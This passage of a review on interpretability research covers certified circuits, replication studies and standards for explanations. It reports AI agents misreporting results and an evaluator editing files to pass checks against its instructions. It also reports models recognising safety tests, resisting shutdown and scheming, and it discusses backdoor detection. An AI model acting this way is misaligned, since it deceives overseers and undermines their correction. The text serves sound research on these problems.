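4. Keep a connection if the counts show that it would appear in more than a set share of such runs, here 90%. Reject it if it would be absent from more than 90%, and otherwise make no decision. Undecided connections stay out of the final circuit.

The guarantee follows from the deletions. Suppose a connection appears in 90% of runs and someone replaces nine prompts. All nine would be deleted in 0.95⁹, or 63%, of runs, and the replacement can't affect those. At worst, the connection disappears from the other 37%. It would still appear in 53% of runs, which is a majority. With ten replacements, the worst case falls just below half. In general, if τ is the required share and p is the probability of deletion, the guarantee covers

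r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

edits, where the brackets mean rounding down. For τ = 0.9 and p = 0.95, r is 9.

Anani and colleagues state that the certified circuit stays unchanged within this limit, but their proof covers only the majority vote. A connection whose share of the vote fell from 90% to 53% would keep its majority but miss the 90% requirement, so rerunning the whole method on the edited dataset could leave it out. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence, after a Bonferroni correction for the number of components. That figure accounts for chance in the random deletions and isn't the probability that the circuit is correct.

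A guarantee that covers more edits to the dataset requires deleting more prompts. For Greater-Than, Anani and colleagues report a guarantee that holds for up to 50 edits to a dataset of 100 prompts, with a deletion probability of 99%. The discovery algorithm then has an average of one prompt per run, and none in about 37% of runs.

The method can be fast if it saves the scores for each example and reuses them. In a timing test on an image model, one ordinary run took about a second and 1,000 separate runs took 1,007 seconds. Reusing saved scores reduced the total to 2.4 seconds. This shortcut suits algorithms that score each example separately. ACDC would be harder to speed up this way because each of its decisions depends on the connections it has already deleted.

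On held-out prompts, the certified circuits in GPT-2 small had 100% accuracy on all three language tasks, with 38% to 75% fewer connections than ordinary EAP-IG circuits. Anani and colleagues chose the best settings for each task and reported the circuit size with the highest accuracy, so the improvement may be smaller on data not used to make those choices.

Stability also doesn't make a circuit faithful. On photographs chosen to fool image classifiers, the full model classified 7% correctly, while the certified circuits classified 94% correctly. Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of its own class. A circuit that answered "crocodile" for every image would score 100% on crocodiles, and it could also pass the stability test.

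## Replication in other models and by other researchers

All 1,000 runs behind a certified circuit use one model, one discovery algorithm and one team's code, so a bug in the code or a quirk of the model would affect every run. Researchers can repeat a study in four main ways, and each rules out a different kind of error.

| Kind | What changes | What success rules out | What could still be wrong |
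|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Nothing: same code, data and model | Missing steps and results that nobody can regenerate | A bug that gives the same wrong answer every time |
| Replication on new data | The prompts | A result that depends on the original prompts | The model may be unusual |
| Replication in new models | The model | A quirk of one training run | The method may mislead in every model |
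| Replication by a different method | The test or the discovery algorithm | An artefact of one method | Both methods may share a false assumption |

Researchers don't use "replication" and "reproduction" consistently. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* calls an exact rerun a replication and a rerun under varied conditions a reproduction, the reverse of the definitions in the table.

Variengien replicated the study of the indirect-object circuit with a different method, causal scrubbing. Other researchers have since repeated parts of the study with new code and in new models.

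### The indirect-object study in new code

Rewriting an experiment's code keeps the original method but makes old bugs unlikely to recur. In *MURANO*, a paper presenting a software framework for interpretability experiments, Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) did this for selected results from the indirect-object study. They replaced each head's output at the final word with its output on an altered prompt. The three largest drops in the logit difference came from the three published name movers, and the two largest rises came from the two negative name movers. The name movers placed 46% to 81% of their attention on the indirect object, compared with a published average of 59%.

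The S-inhibition heads' effect on the name movers' queries replicated less well. In the new code, patching that route lowered the logit difference for two name movers, by 29% and 23% of the gap between original and altered prompts, and raised it by 5% for the third. Mean ablation of all three name movers left the logit difference almost unchanged (3.48 before and 3.52 after), so this test doesn't show that GPT-2 small needs them. Backup heads may have compensated, as they did in the original study.

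Bayat Makou and colleagues also rebuilt part of a study that had found a direction in Llama 2 13B's activations separating true statements from false ones. Adding or subtracting this direction changed the model's judgements by almost the same amount as in the original study, with effects of 0.88 and 0.98 compared with 0.85 and 0.97. But the accuracy of classifiers trained on the same activations differed from the published figures by up to 10.5 percentage points. Because some results in a study can replicate more closely than others, researchers need to say which ones they repeated.

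### The same tasks in other models

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) made the first large comparison across model sizes in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They used Pythia, a family of models whose developers saved copies throughout training. They worked out how the fully trained Pythia-160M identifies indirect objects, then checked whether the same steps mattered earlier in training and in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

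For each step, they divided the effect of ablating the heads responsible for it by the effect of ablating everything that could have contributed to it. Once the circuit had formed, this ratio was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. It stayed fairly stable for the rest of training.

The individual heads were less stable. One head in Pythia-160M became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion. The model's performance didn't fall, apparently because other heads compensated. A list of heads may therefore describe a model at only one point in its training, even if the algorithm lasts much longer.

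The algorithm was broadly similar across models, but its details differed. Pythia-160M didn't use duplicate token heads, although other Pythia models did. Pythia also has heads like GPT-2 small's negative name movers, but they help with the task by lowering the wrong name's score.

The measurements could also have missed new mechanisms, because they covered only steps already found in Pythia-160M. If those steps account for a 50% share, other mechanisms could account for much of the rest. Tigges and colleagues studied one model family and a few simple tasks, and thought it very possible that harder tasks would show different trends.

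Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, found larger differences between two model families, Pythia and Qwen2.5. Each attention head in Pythia computes its own keys and values, whereas Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. Venkatesh ablated heads one after another, starting with the most important, and counted how many ablations it took to remove 80% of a model's performance.

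| Model | Indirect objects | Repeated sequences (induction) | Facts known to the whole family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | Could not do the task | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Circuit concentration varied more with model family than with model size. Venkatesh concludes that attention architecture predicts concentration better than parameter count does, and that large models with grouped-query attention may be easier to study than researchers assume.

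The two families clearly differ, but the cause is uncertain. Besides their architecture, Pythia and Qwen2.5 have different training data, training methods and tokenizers, as Venkatesh acknowledges. Isolating the effect of the architecture would require models that differ only in their attention. The prompts for facts also differed, since Pythia completed sentences and Qwen2.5 answered questions.

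Part of the gap may come from how the ablations are counted. According to Venkatesh, ablating one shared set of keys and values disrupts every head that uses it, which is six heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B. If all six ablations on the induction task worked this way, they could have disrupted up to 36 heads, compared with 22 in Pythia-1.4B.

It's also unclear whether the critical heads in Qwen2.5 are specific to these tasks. In the two larger models, the most important head for both names and facts was in the first layer, where an ablation might disrupt the processing of almost any text. The control ablations were in other layers, so they don't rule this out.

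The number of ablations needed also depended on the data. Pythia-6.9B needed 93 ablations on the 84 facts that all three Pythia models could recall, but only 4 on the 357 facts that it could recall itself. Venkatesh reports a single ablation for Qwen2.5 on both sets, but elsewhere in the text gives eight for Qwen2.5-0.5B. A replication in a new model therefore needs to keep the data fixed, or test several datasets in each model.

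### What can correspond between two models

Researchers can't compare models by matching head numbers. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so head 6 in one model has no reason to do the same job as head 6 in another. Trott proposes five respects in which two mechanisms can correspond:

| Respect | What the two models would share |
|---|---|
| Function | Heads that do the same job, wherever they are |
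| Position | Heads at a similar depth, such as the middle layers |
| Development | Heads that appear after a similar amount of training |
| Relations | Heads with similar connections, such as an induction head that relies on a previous token head |
| Configuration | Heads whose weights or activations have a similar geometry |

Trott considers a shared function the only strict requirement for saying that two circuits do the same thing. Correspondence in other respects strengthens that claim and shows more precisely what researchers can predict about one model from a finding about another.

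To try out the framework, Trott examined heads that attend to the previous token. The study covered Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine versions of each that started from different random weights. For each head, Trott calculated

R = (1 / (n − 1)) Σ A(i, i − 1)

where n is the number of tokens in a sentence, A(i, i − 1) is the attention from token i to the one before it, and the sum runs from the second token to the last. R is therefore the average share of attention that the head gives to the previous token.

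In all four model sizes, this behaviour appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, although larger models developed it slightly earlier and more strongly. The heads' location varied much more than the timing. In the smallest models, they tended to be in layer 3 for some starting weights and layer 4 for others.

Training curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. These figures overstate the similarity somewhat, because any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will be highly correlated. Trott measured only attention patterns, so the study doesn't show that the heads have the same effect on the output. Trott also deliberately chose an easy case, using models about as alike as separately trained models can be, and reasoned that if generalisation is a realistic aim, it should work at least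 there.

One objection is that automated methods could find the circuit in each new model, so nobody would need to generalise. Trott replies that researchers would still need a way to describe how the circuits differ and to explain why.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to determine whether two models use the same algorithm without first describing it. Their method works as follows:

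1. Make variants of models A and B by changing parts outside each model's circuit. If the circuit is right, these changes shouldn't affect the algorithm.
2. Measure how well a linear map can convert one variant's activations into another's.
3. Check whether a variant of A is closer to another variant of A than to a variant of B. Do the same starting from B.
4. Repeat this n times, and let s be the number of comparisons in which the variant of the same model was closer.

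The score is 1 − |s/n − 1|, where n is the number of rounds and s is the number of comparisons in which a variant of the same model is closer. Each round has two comparisons. If the models are indistinguishable, the variant of the same model should be closer about half the time, so s is about n and the score is about 1. If that variant is always closer, s is 2n and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva tested the score on a task for which they had written the algorithms. A network had to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their algorithms sorted the list and two counted its elements, and they made 100 transformers for each algorithm. Transformers with the same algorithm had high scores. Scores averaged 0.43 within the group of four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

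On the indirect-object task, the average scores within the GPT-2 and Pythia families were 0.73 or higher, but the average between the families was only 0.13. This agrees with earlier evidence that the two families use different circuits. However, different algorithms may not have caused the low score, because the families also have different training data, which could make their activations dissimilar even if they used the same algorithm. A harder test would compare ordinary language models from different families that are already known to share an algorithm.

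Sun and Toneva also suggest that interpreting Pythia-160M is enough because it is equivalent to Pythia-2.8B on this task. That goes too far if the aim is to know which parts a model uses, because Pythia-160M lacks the duplicate token heads that Tigges and colleagues found in other Pythia models. Intermediate scores are hard to interpret. GPT-2 scored 0.48 when Sun and Toneva compared its ordinary next-word predictions with its identification of parts of speech, and nobody has shown that the two tasks share an algorithm. The method also requires a correct circuit for each model, since a wrong one could lead researchers to alter parts that matter.

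### Evaluating research by running its code

Before repeating a study in a new model, researchers need to know whether its own code works. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI agent that evaluates interpretability research by running the code as well as reading the report. It makes three kinds of check:

- Coherence: whether the conclusions match the recorded results, and whether the code follows the plan.
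- Reproducibility: whether the code runs, and whether a new session that hasn't seen the report can obtain results within 5% of the original ones.
- Generalisability: whether the finding or method works on at least one new example, such as another model or input.

They applied it to 30 projects. Ten were published projects by human researchers, and an AI research agent had produced the other 20. Ten of the agent's projects were attempts to replicate known results, including the indirect-object, induction and Greater-Than circuits. The other ten were on open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm.

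Over 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. A project failed a check if it failed in any of the evaluator's three runs, and some checks covered minor matters such as redundant code, so these rates don't mean that most of the findings were false. The human projects passed 79% of individual checks, and the two groups of AI projects passed 75% and 76%. The most common coherence failure was a lack of error bars or statistical tests, which affected all 20 AI projects and four of the ten human ones.

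In one serious failure, the research agent tried to replicate the indirect-object circuit and wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although its circuit had kept −4.2% of the model's logit difference, meaning that it slightly favoured the wrong name. The agent had assembled its own circuit, so this result isn't evidence against the published one. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published conclusion from its training data. If so, an AI system's agreement with a famous paper is weak evidence unless someone checks the numbers.

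In another project, on how a model completes acronyms, the research agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between the circuit's and the model's scores. The evaluator got 0.72 because it used the full dataset, while the agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so. One human project lacked the code for some of its published experiments, and another included a notebook file that wouldn't open.

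Human experts used the same checklists and identified 87 problems. The evaluator found 67 of these and reported 51 others. Some of the 51 are probably disagreements about the checklist rather than errors the experts missed. For example, the evaluator and the experts agreed on whether code was redundant in only 30% to 40% of projects. The experts' judgements also have some uncertainty, because the experts were three of the paper's authors and one was assigned to each project.

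The full evaluator, which could run the code, agreed with the experts on more than 80% of checks, but agreement averaged about 45% for versions that could only read. The evaluator also needed supervision, because in early runs it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, even though its instructions forbade this.

The generalisability checks are much weaker than other researchers' transfer tests and cross-model comparisons, because one successful example is enough to pass. In some cases, the evaluator checked only whether early layers had a broadly similar function in another model, which the experts considered insufficient.

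### Audit guidelines and replication organisations

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, the June 2026 call for continuous review, proposes that researchers develop shared guidelines from the problems they find in each other's work. Its example guidelines include testing descriptions on held-out data, running methods on null baselines, and checking whether sparse autoencoders find the same features when trained again. Researchers would debate each guideline in public and revise it as evidence accumulated.

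Auditors need to do more than rerun a study. In a hypothetical medical example, researchers claim to have found the components that a model uses to flag possible heart attacks. Auditors reproduce the main results with new random seeds and similar prompts, but notice that the study measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When they instead measure the logit difference between "urgent" and "not urgent", several supposedly important components have little or no effect, so the causal claim fails even though the original results reproduce.

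The paper also includes a small trial audit. A language model read a written explanation of a toy indirect-object circuit and checked it against ten guidelines. The explanation passed eight, including evidence that the circuit is sufficient and necessary, tests on held-out data and comparison with null baselines. It failed two because it didn't report:

- whether the circuit stayed the same across random seeds
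- whether breaking ties differently, when several components seemed equally unimportant, would have produced another circuit

This audit checks only whether a text reports the evidence, so passing it doesn't show that the evidence exists or is correct. The −4.2% circuit shows how far a written conclusion can differ from the underlying result. A checklist could be a useful first step, but verifying a result still requires running the code.

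*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* describes Second Look Research as a centralised effort to produce open-source replications of interpretability and AI safety studies. *Summer AI Safety Opportunities at UChicago XLab*, a forum announcement, mentions a 2026 Second Look fellowship and a search for a full-time cofounder. In *zroe1's Shortform*, the organisation's contact, zroe1, also invited others to help replicate safety papers. One person who had tried to set up the code for many such papers replied that they had noticed no particular pattern in the problems they met.

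### What discourages replication

Checking other people's work takes time and brings little credit. The experts in the study by Bai and colleagues spent an average of 2.2 hours on each project, averaging about 3.4 hours on those by human researchers. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* argues that researchers face pressure to publish new findings, while a replication, a negative result or a correction to one figure often isn't enough for a paper. Such results end up in forum comments and private messages, where others may never find them. Variengien's causal scrubbing results, for example, appeared in a comment on a forum post. The platform the paper proposes would give researchers a public record of their reviews and partial contributions, though nobody yet knows whether this would be enough to attract them.

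Some people worry that the field is too young for standards, or that fixed rules would discourage new methods. In response, the paper proposes keeping guidelines minimal and open to revision, and not treating meeting them as proof that a study is right.

Limited access to models makes replication difficult. Trott points out that few developers release training checkpoints or versions of a model trained from different random initial weights. Most studies of how mechanisms develop during training or vary between runs therefore use a handful of open families such as Pythia, which may not represent the models that people use most.

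Outsiders can't read or replace a closed model's activations, so they can't repeat an ablation or patching experiment on it. They can test whether the proposed mechanism correctly predicts the model's answers to new prompts, but several mechanisms may predict the same answers. They can also look for the mechanism in an open model, but failing to find it there wouldn't show that the original claim was wrong.

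## How strict the standard should be

A mechanism can replicate in new models and new code and still account for only half of a behaviour. Researchers disagree about whether that is good enough. Some require the model's behaviour to stay the same under every replacement of internal activations that the explanation permits. Others judge an explanation by its practical use, or by whether it predicts how the model will behave on new inputs.

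### Surviving every permitted replacement

Chan and colleagues took the strictest view when they designed causal scrubbing, which replaces a model's activations in every way that should leave its behavior unchanged if the explanation is correct. On this view, a low score means that the explanation is incomplete, though the parts it names may still be important. Researchers can then look for what is missing or claim less.

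Unpublished work by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research shows how an incomplete explanation can seem complete. Greenblatt studied how language models with two to four layers choose between "is" and "was" as the next word (Shlegeris and Greenblatt, 2026, *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*). The choice between these words accounted for a relatively large part of the models' loss, whereas researchers often pick behaviours that look easy to explain. Greenblatt found many small heuristics. Individual words pushed the prediction towards "is" or "was", combinations of words adjusted it further, and no simple summary covered all the heuristics. Changing one heuristic could shift the prediction, so an experiment that revealed only part of how the model makes the choice might seem to have explained all of it. Greenblatt warns that results from such small models may not fully transfer to larger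 ones.

When Redwood Research published causal scrubbing in 2022, Neel Nanda welcomed it but worried that its standard for a real circuit was too strict. The disagreement continued in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), a dialogue between Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues. Nanda argued that any ablation pushes a model away from its usual states, for example by upsetting the balance between two heads that normally cancel each other out. Some of the lost performance may therefore come from this disruption rather than from a flaw in the explanation being tested.

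The sceptics replied that the explanation might be wrong in an important way. Nanda was open to retraining the rest of the model around the explanation so that it could adapt to the unusual activations. If performance recovered, those activations would be a plausible cause of the earlier drop. But retraining could also teach the model to do whatever the explanation had left out, so a recovery wouldn't rule out the sceptics' view.

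Nobody could say what a score of 50% meant, either. The score depends on a baseline, which is usually a badly damaged model, and even a weak model does much better than that baseline. Suppose a large model has a loss of 2, a small model has a loss of 3, and ablation raises the large model's loss to 10. The small model would score (10 − 3)/(10 − 2), or 87.5%. An explanation of the large model with the same score might cover only what the small model can already do.

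Greenblatt therefore wanted an explanation of a whole large model to capture about 99% of its performance. By a rough calculation, an explanation that captured less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would do no better than GPT-3.5, even measured against a baseline that uses only the frequencies of tokens or pairs of tokens. Nanda found this point compelling but replied that GPT-4's advantage came mostly from a few crucial places where it was right and GPT-3.5 was wrong. If so, the overall percentage doesn't show whether an explanation covers those places, because one that scores 99% could miss them and one that scores much less could include them.

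Nanda's best example of a component explained on ordinary text was a "copy suppression" head in GPT-2 small, which lowers the score of words that have already appeared. The explanation recovered 77% of the head's effect, but a more specific version recovered only 30% to 40%. The sceptics didn't consider the explanation complete, and suggested that explanations might need to be reliable to "many nines". Nanda thought even 99% was unrealistic if models are largely stacks of simple heuristics that interact in complicated ways.

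Raising the score required to pass causal scrubbing would not rule out every false hypothesis, because a false hypothesis can get a perfect score when its errors cancel out. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* reports such cases on synthetic graphs with known correct explanations, although scrubbing did identify the true hypotheses. A hypothesis that every part of the network matters would also pass, since it permits no replacements.

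### Judging by use

Buck Shlegeris, who led the work on causal scrubbing, later concluded that researchers could not faithfully explain any models except toy ones. On this view, they should judge work on model internals by how much it helps with downstream tasks, such as detecting a harmful behaviour.

Shlegeris and Greenblatt trace the change of mind to late 2022. Their team had applied causal scrubbing to several published explanations and found the scores unimpressive. They then listed problems that might require access to a model's internals, and for most of them the best first project didn't involve an explanation that people could understand. In a later project to detect backdoors, which are hidden triggers for bad behaviour, the team began with complicated methods inspired partly by causal scrubbing, then found that simple baselines did better. Shlegeris now thinks interpretability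 research can still be worthwhile, but for reasons other than the original hope of full explanations.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team said it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now measures progress with proxy tasks, which are tasks on today's models that give objective feedback and stand in for a larger safety goal.

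The DeepMind team's main evidence is its own experience with sparse autoencoders, which it worked on for much of 2024. Researchers found designs that reconstructed activations with less error, but the team couldn't say what a lower, still non-zero error meant, just as it is hard to say what a score of 50% means. Proxy tasks were more informative. The team had predicted that a classifier built on a few autoencoder features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary classifier, and this turned out to be mostly false. As a result, the team gave the research a lower priority, though it still recommended autoencoders for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

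The team's example of success comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a misalignment rate of 0% in safety tests, partly because it had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a vector associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They did not need a full account of how the model recognises a test to do this.

The same example shows the main weakness of judging by use, which is that a method can work even when the explanation of why it works is wrong. If the vector also contained concepts related to misalignment, subtracting it could have caused some of the bad behaviour instead of revealing it, and the 8% would partly measure the effect of the intervention. The DeepMind team doesn't think this happened but calls it an important possibility to check. It also describes a hypothetical lie detector that responds only to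 explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". The detector would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but fail on a model that deceives more subtly.

The forum post *The pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that the standard affects which research survives. Interpretability methods take extra work, yet they have to compete with methods that ignore a model's internals. According to the post, the research that survives is whatever beats those methods, which may not be the research that produces understanding.

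The DeepMind team can reply that a proxy task may itself test understanding. In one such task, some researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others who didn't know the goal tried to find it. A task can also be as simple as predicting the effect of an intervention. The team recommends testing methods on different data and changing any proxy that stops tracking the researchers' real goal. These safeguards can expose a wrong explanation only if somebody chooses a task on which that explanation would fail.

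Judging explanations by usefulness can also favour ones that describe no internal mechanism. When Gemini 2.5 Pro interfered with a script that would shut it down, the team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. They changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, and the model always complied. That was enough to explain Gemini's behaviour in this setting. But the nonprofit Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt, so this explanation may not cover other models.

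### Judging by prediction

A third proposal is that researchers understand a mechanism when they can use it to predict behaviour on unseen inputs. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that falsifiable and reproducible claims still may not be enough to act on. In its example, a machine translation model could be interpreted as using a person's profession as a stand-in for gender or as representing gender directly. Both interpretations can replicate on the original data, but a sentence about a female mechanic could distinguish them, because a model that relies on professions might translate "mechanic" as masculine.

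In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li and colleagues trained a population of models on bracket strings that two rules classified equally well. Under the EQUAL-COUNT rule, a string is valid if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. Under the NESTED rule, the brackets must also pair up in the right order. The string "())(" satisfies only the first rule, so how a model classifies strings like it reveals which rule the model has learned.

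Li and colleagues tried to predict how models would behave on new strings from their internals on familiar strings alone. Models with attention heads that followed the nesting of the brackets usually applied the NESTED rule to new strings. But in one version of the experiment, with models that process text from left to right, ablating this structure did not change behaviour on the new strings. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* suggests that models may keep vestigial circuits from rules they used earlier in training. A structure can therefore predict a model's behaviour without being the mechanism behind it.

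Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, asked whether parts of a model with a known causal role are better predictors of whether its answers will be right. They used five tasks, including identifying indirect objects, answering general knowledge questions and judging whether a price lies between two limits. They created unfamiliar inputs by changing details that shouldn't matter, such as replacing dollar signs with lira signs or using names from another language.

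Their best method, counterfactual simulation, works as follows on the price task:

1. Use interchange interventions on familiar prompts to find the activations that hold a key variable, such as whether the price is above the lower limit.
2. Run the model on a new prompt with a lira sign, and save those activations and the model's answer.
3. Insert the activations into runs on several familiar prompts.
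4. Measure how much probability the model now gives to the answer it gave on the new prompt. A high probability suggests that the answer was right.

The method doesn't require the right answer to the new prompt, but it does assume that a model that still computes the key variable is still using the solution that worked on familiar prompts.

Huang and colleagues scored predictions by AUC-ROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. On familiar prompts, methods based on causal variables roughly matched or slightly beat the model's own confidence. On unfamiliar prompts, they clearly beat both confidence and classifiers trained on other activations. Counterfactual simulation raised the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods.

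This is good evidence that knowing a mechanism can help where ordinary indicators fail. It is weaker evidence that the mechanism is complete, since researchers had identified only partial mechanisms for the more open-ended tasks. The method also predicts only whether an answer is right, not which mistake the model will make. Huang and colleagues note that their score measures how well an answer survives changes of context. Answers that survive may tend to be right even if the proposed algorithm is partly wrong.

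The AIMO Interpretability Challenge applies a similar test to much harder problems. In their 2026 proposal, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues ask entrants to predict whether a model that has solved an olympiad mathematics problem would also solve altered versions of it. For example, the template for one geometry problem varies the triangle's side lengths, and a short program computes each new answer. A model counts as fragile on a problem if it fails most of the altered versions.

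The organisers planned 150 training problems, 30 private test problems and at least eight models, which gives about 1,200 training cases and 240 test cases. They tried two baselines on one model with 8 billion parameters:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| Classifier trained on the model's activations | 58.37% (± 7.5) |
| Classifier based on confidence during the model's reasoning | 69.23% (± 10.13) |

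The better baseline does not describe how the model solves a problem, so an entry based on a mechanism has to beat it to show that the mechanism adds anything. Small differences between entries will be hard to interpret. If all 240 test cases were independent, an accuracy of 70% would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points. But the cases come from only 30 problems, and if the models tended to fail on the same problems, the standard error could approach 8 points.

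The bracket experiment shows that successful prediction doesn't prove a mechanism. Supporters of the prediction standard can respond by choosing inputs for which rival explanations lead to different predictions, as in the translation example. This can rule out some explanations, but distinguishing a mechanism from a vestige that always accompanies it still requires ablation.

### Matching the standard to the use

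The right standard depends on what happens if the explanation is wrong or incomplete. In exploration, the usual result is wasted time. Shlegeris thinks that early interpretability researchers should have behaved like biologists with the first microscope, looking at many things and reporting what they saw. An explanation that covers half of a behaviour can be a valuable lead here, if researchers present it as a hypothesis. The DeepMind team suggests limiting this stage, often to about two weeks, and then trying to confirm the insight on a task.

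Debugging needs a stricter standard because someone will change the model based on the explanation. If a translation model relies on professions to infer gender, a developer might try to weaken that link. The repair could fail if the model represents gender in some other way. The explanation therefore has to predict how the repair will affect translations of new sentences and what else it might damage. It doesn't have to account for everything the model does with gender, and testing the repaired model directly can catch many of the explanation's errors.

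The hardest situation is when a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, relies on the absence of a mechanism. Suppose a company argues that its model isn't scheming, meaning secretly pursuing its own goals while appearing to cooperate. Explaining 99% of the model's performance wouldn't rule this out, since the scheming could be in the remaining 1%. The sceptics in the 2023 dialogue argued that even a complete description might not be enough, because parts that look harmless separately could produce scheming together.

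One of them said that even successful interpretability probably wouldn't shift the odds against scheming by more than a factor of ten. A shift that large would reduce a 10% chance of scheming to about 1.1%. That would be useful evidence, but a company might need much more before trusting a model with decisions that could cause a catastrophe.

Showing that a dangerous mechanism is present is easier than showing that one is absent. If researchers use an explanation to construct an input that makes a model try to seize control, other people can run the input and see the result without trusting the explanation or knowing how much of the model it covers.

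Greenblatt doubted that researchers could rule out particular kinds of behaviour without explaining nearly everything, but wanted people to test it. Such a test needs models that are known to scheme. If the builders may use only simple training, the scheming may be much easier to detect than in a model that developed it naturally. Builders with no restrictions can design the model to defeat the detection method, which a natural schemer might not do.

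Nanda has also become more pessimistic about this use. In the dialogue, Nanda thought that certifying a model by listing all its features would require explaining something like 99.9% of it. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda considered the field's most ambitious vision probably dead and saw no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety. A safety case that relies on finding no dangerous mechanism is especially vulnerable to this, because an incomplete search of an unsafe model can also find nothing.
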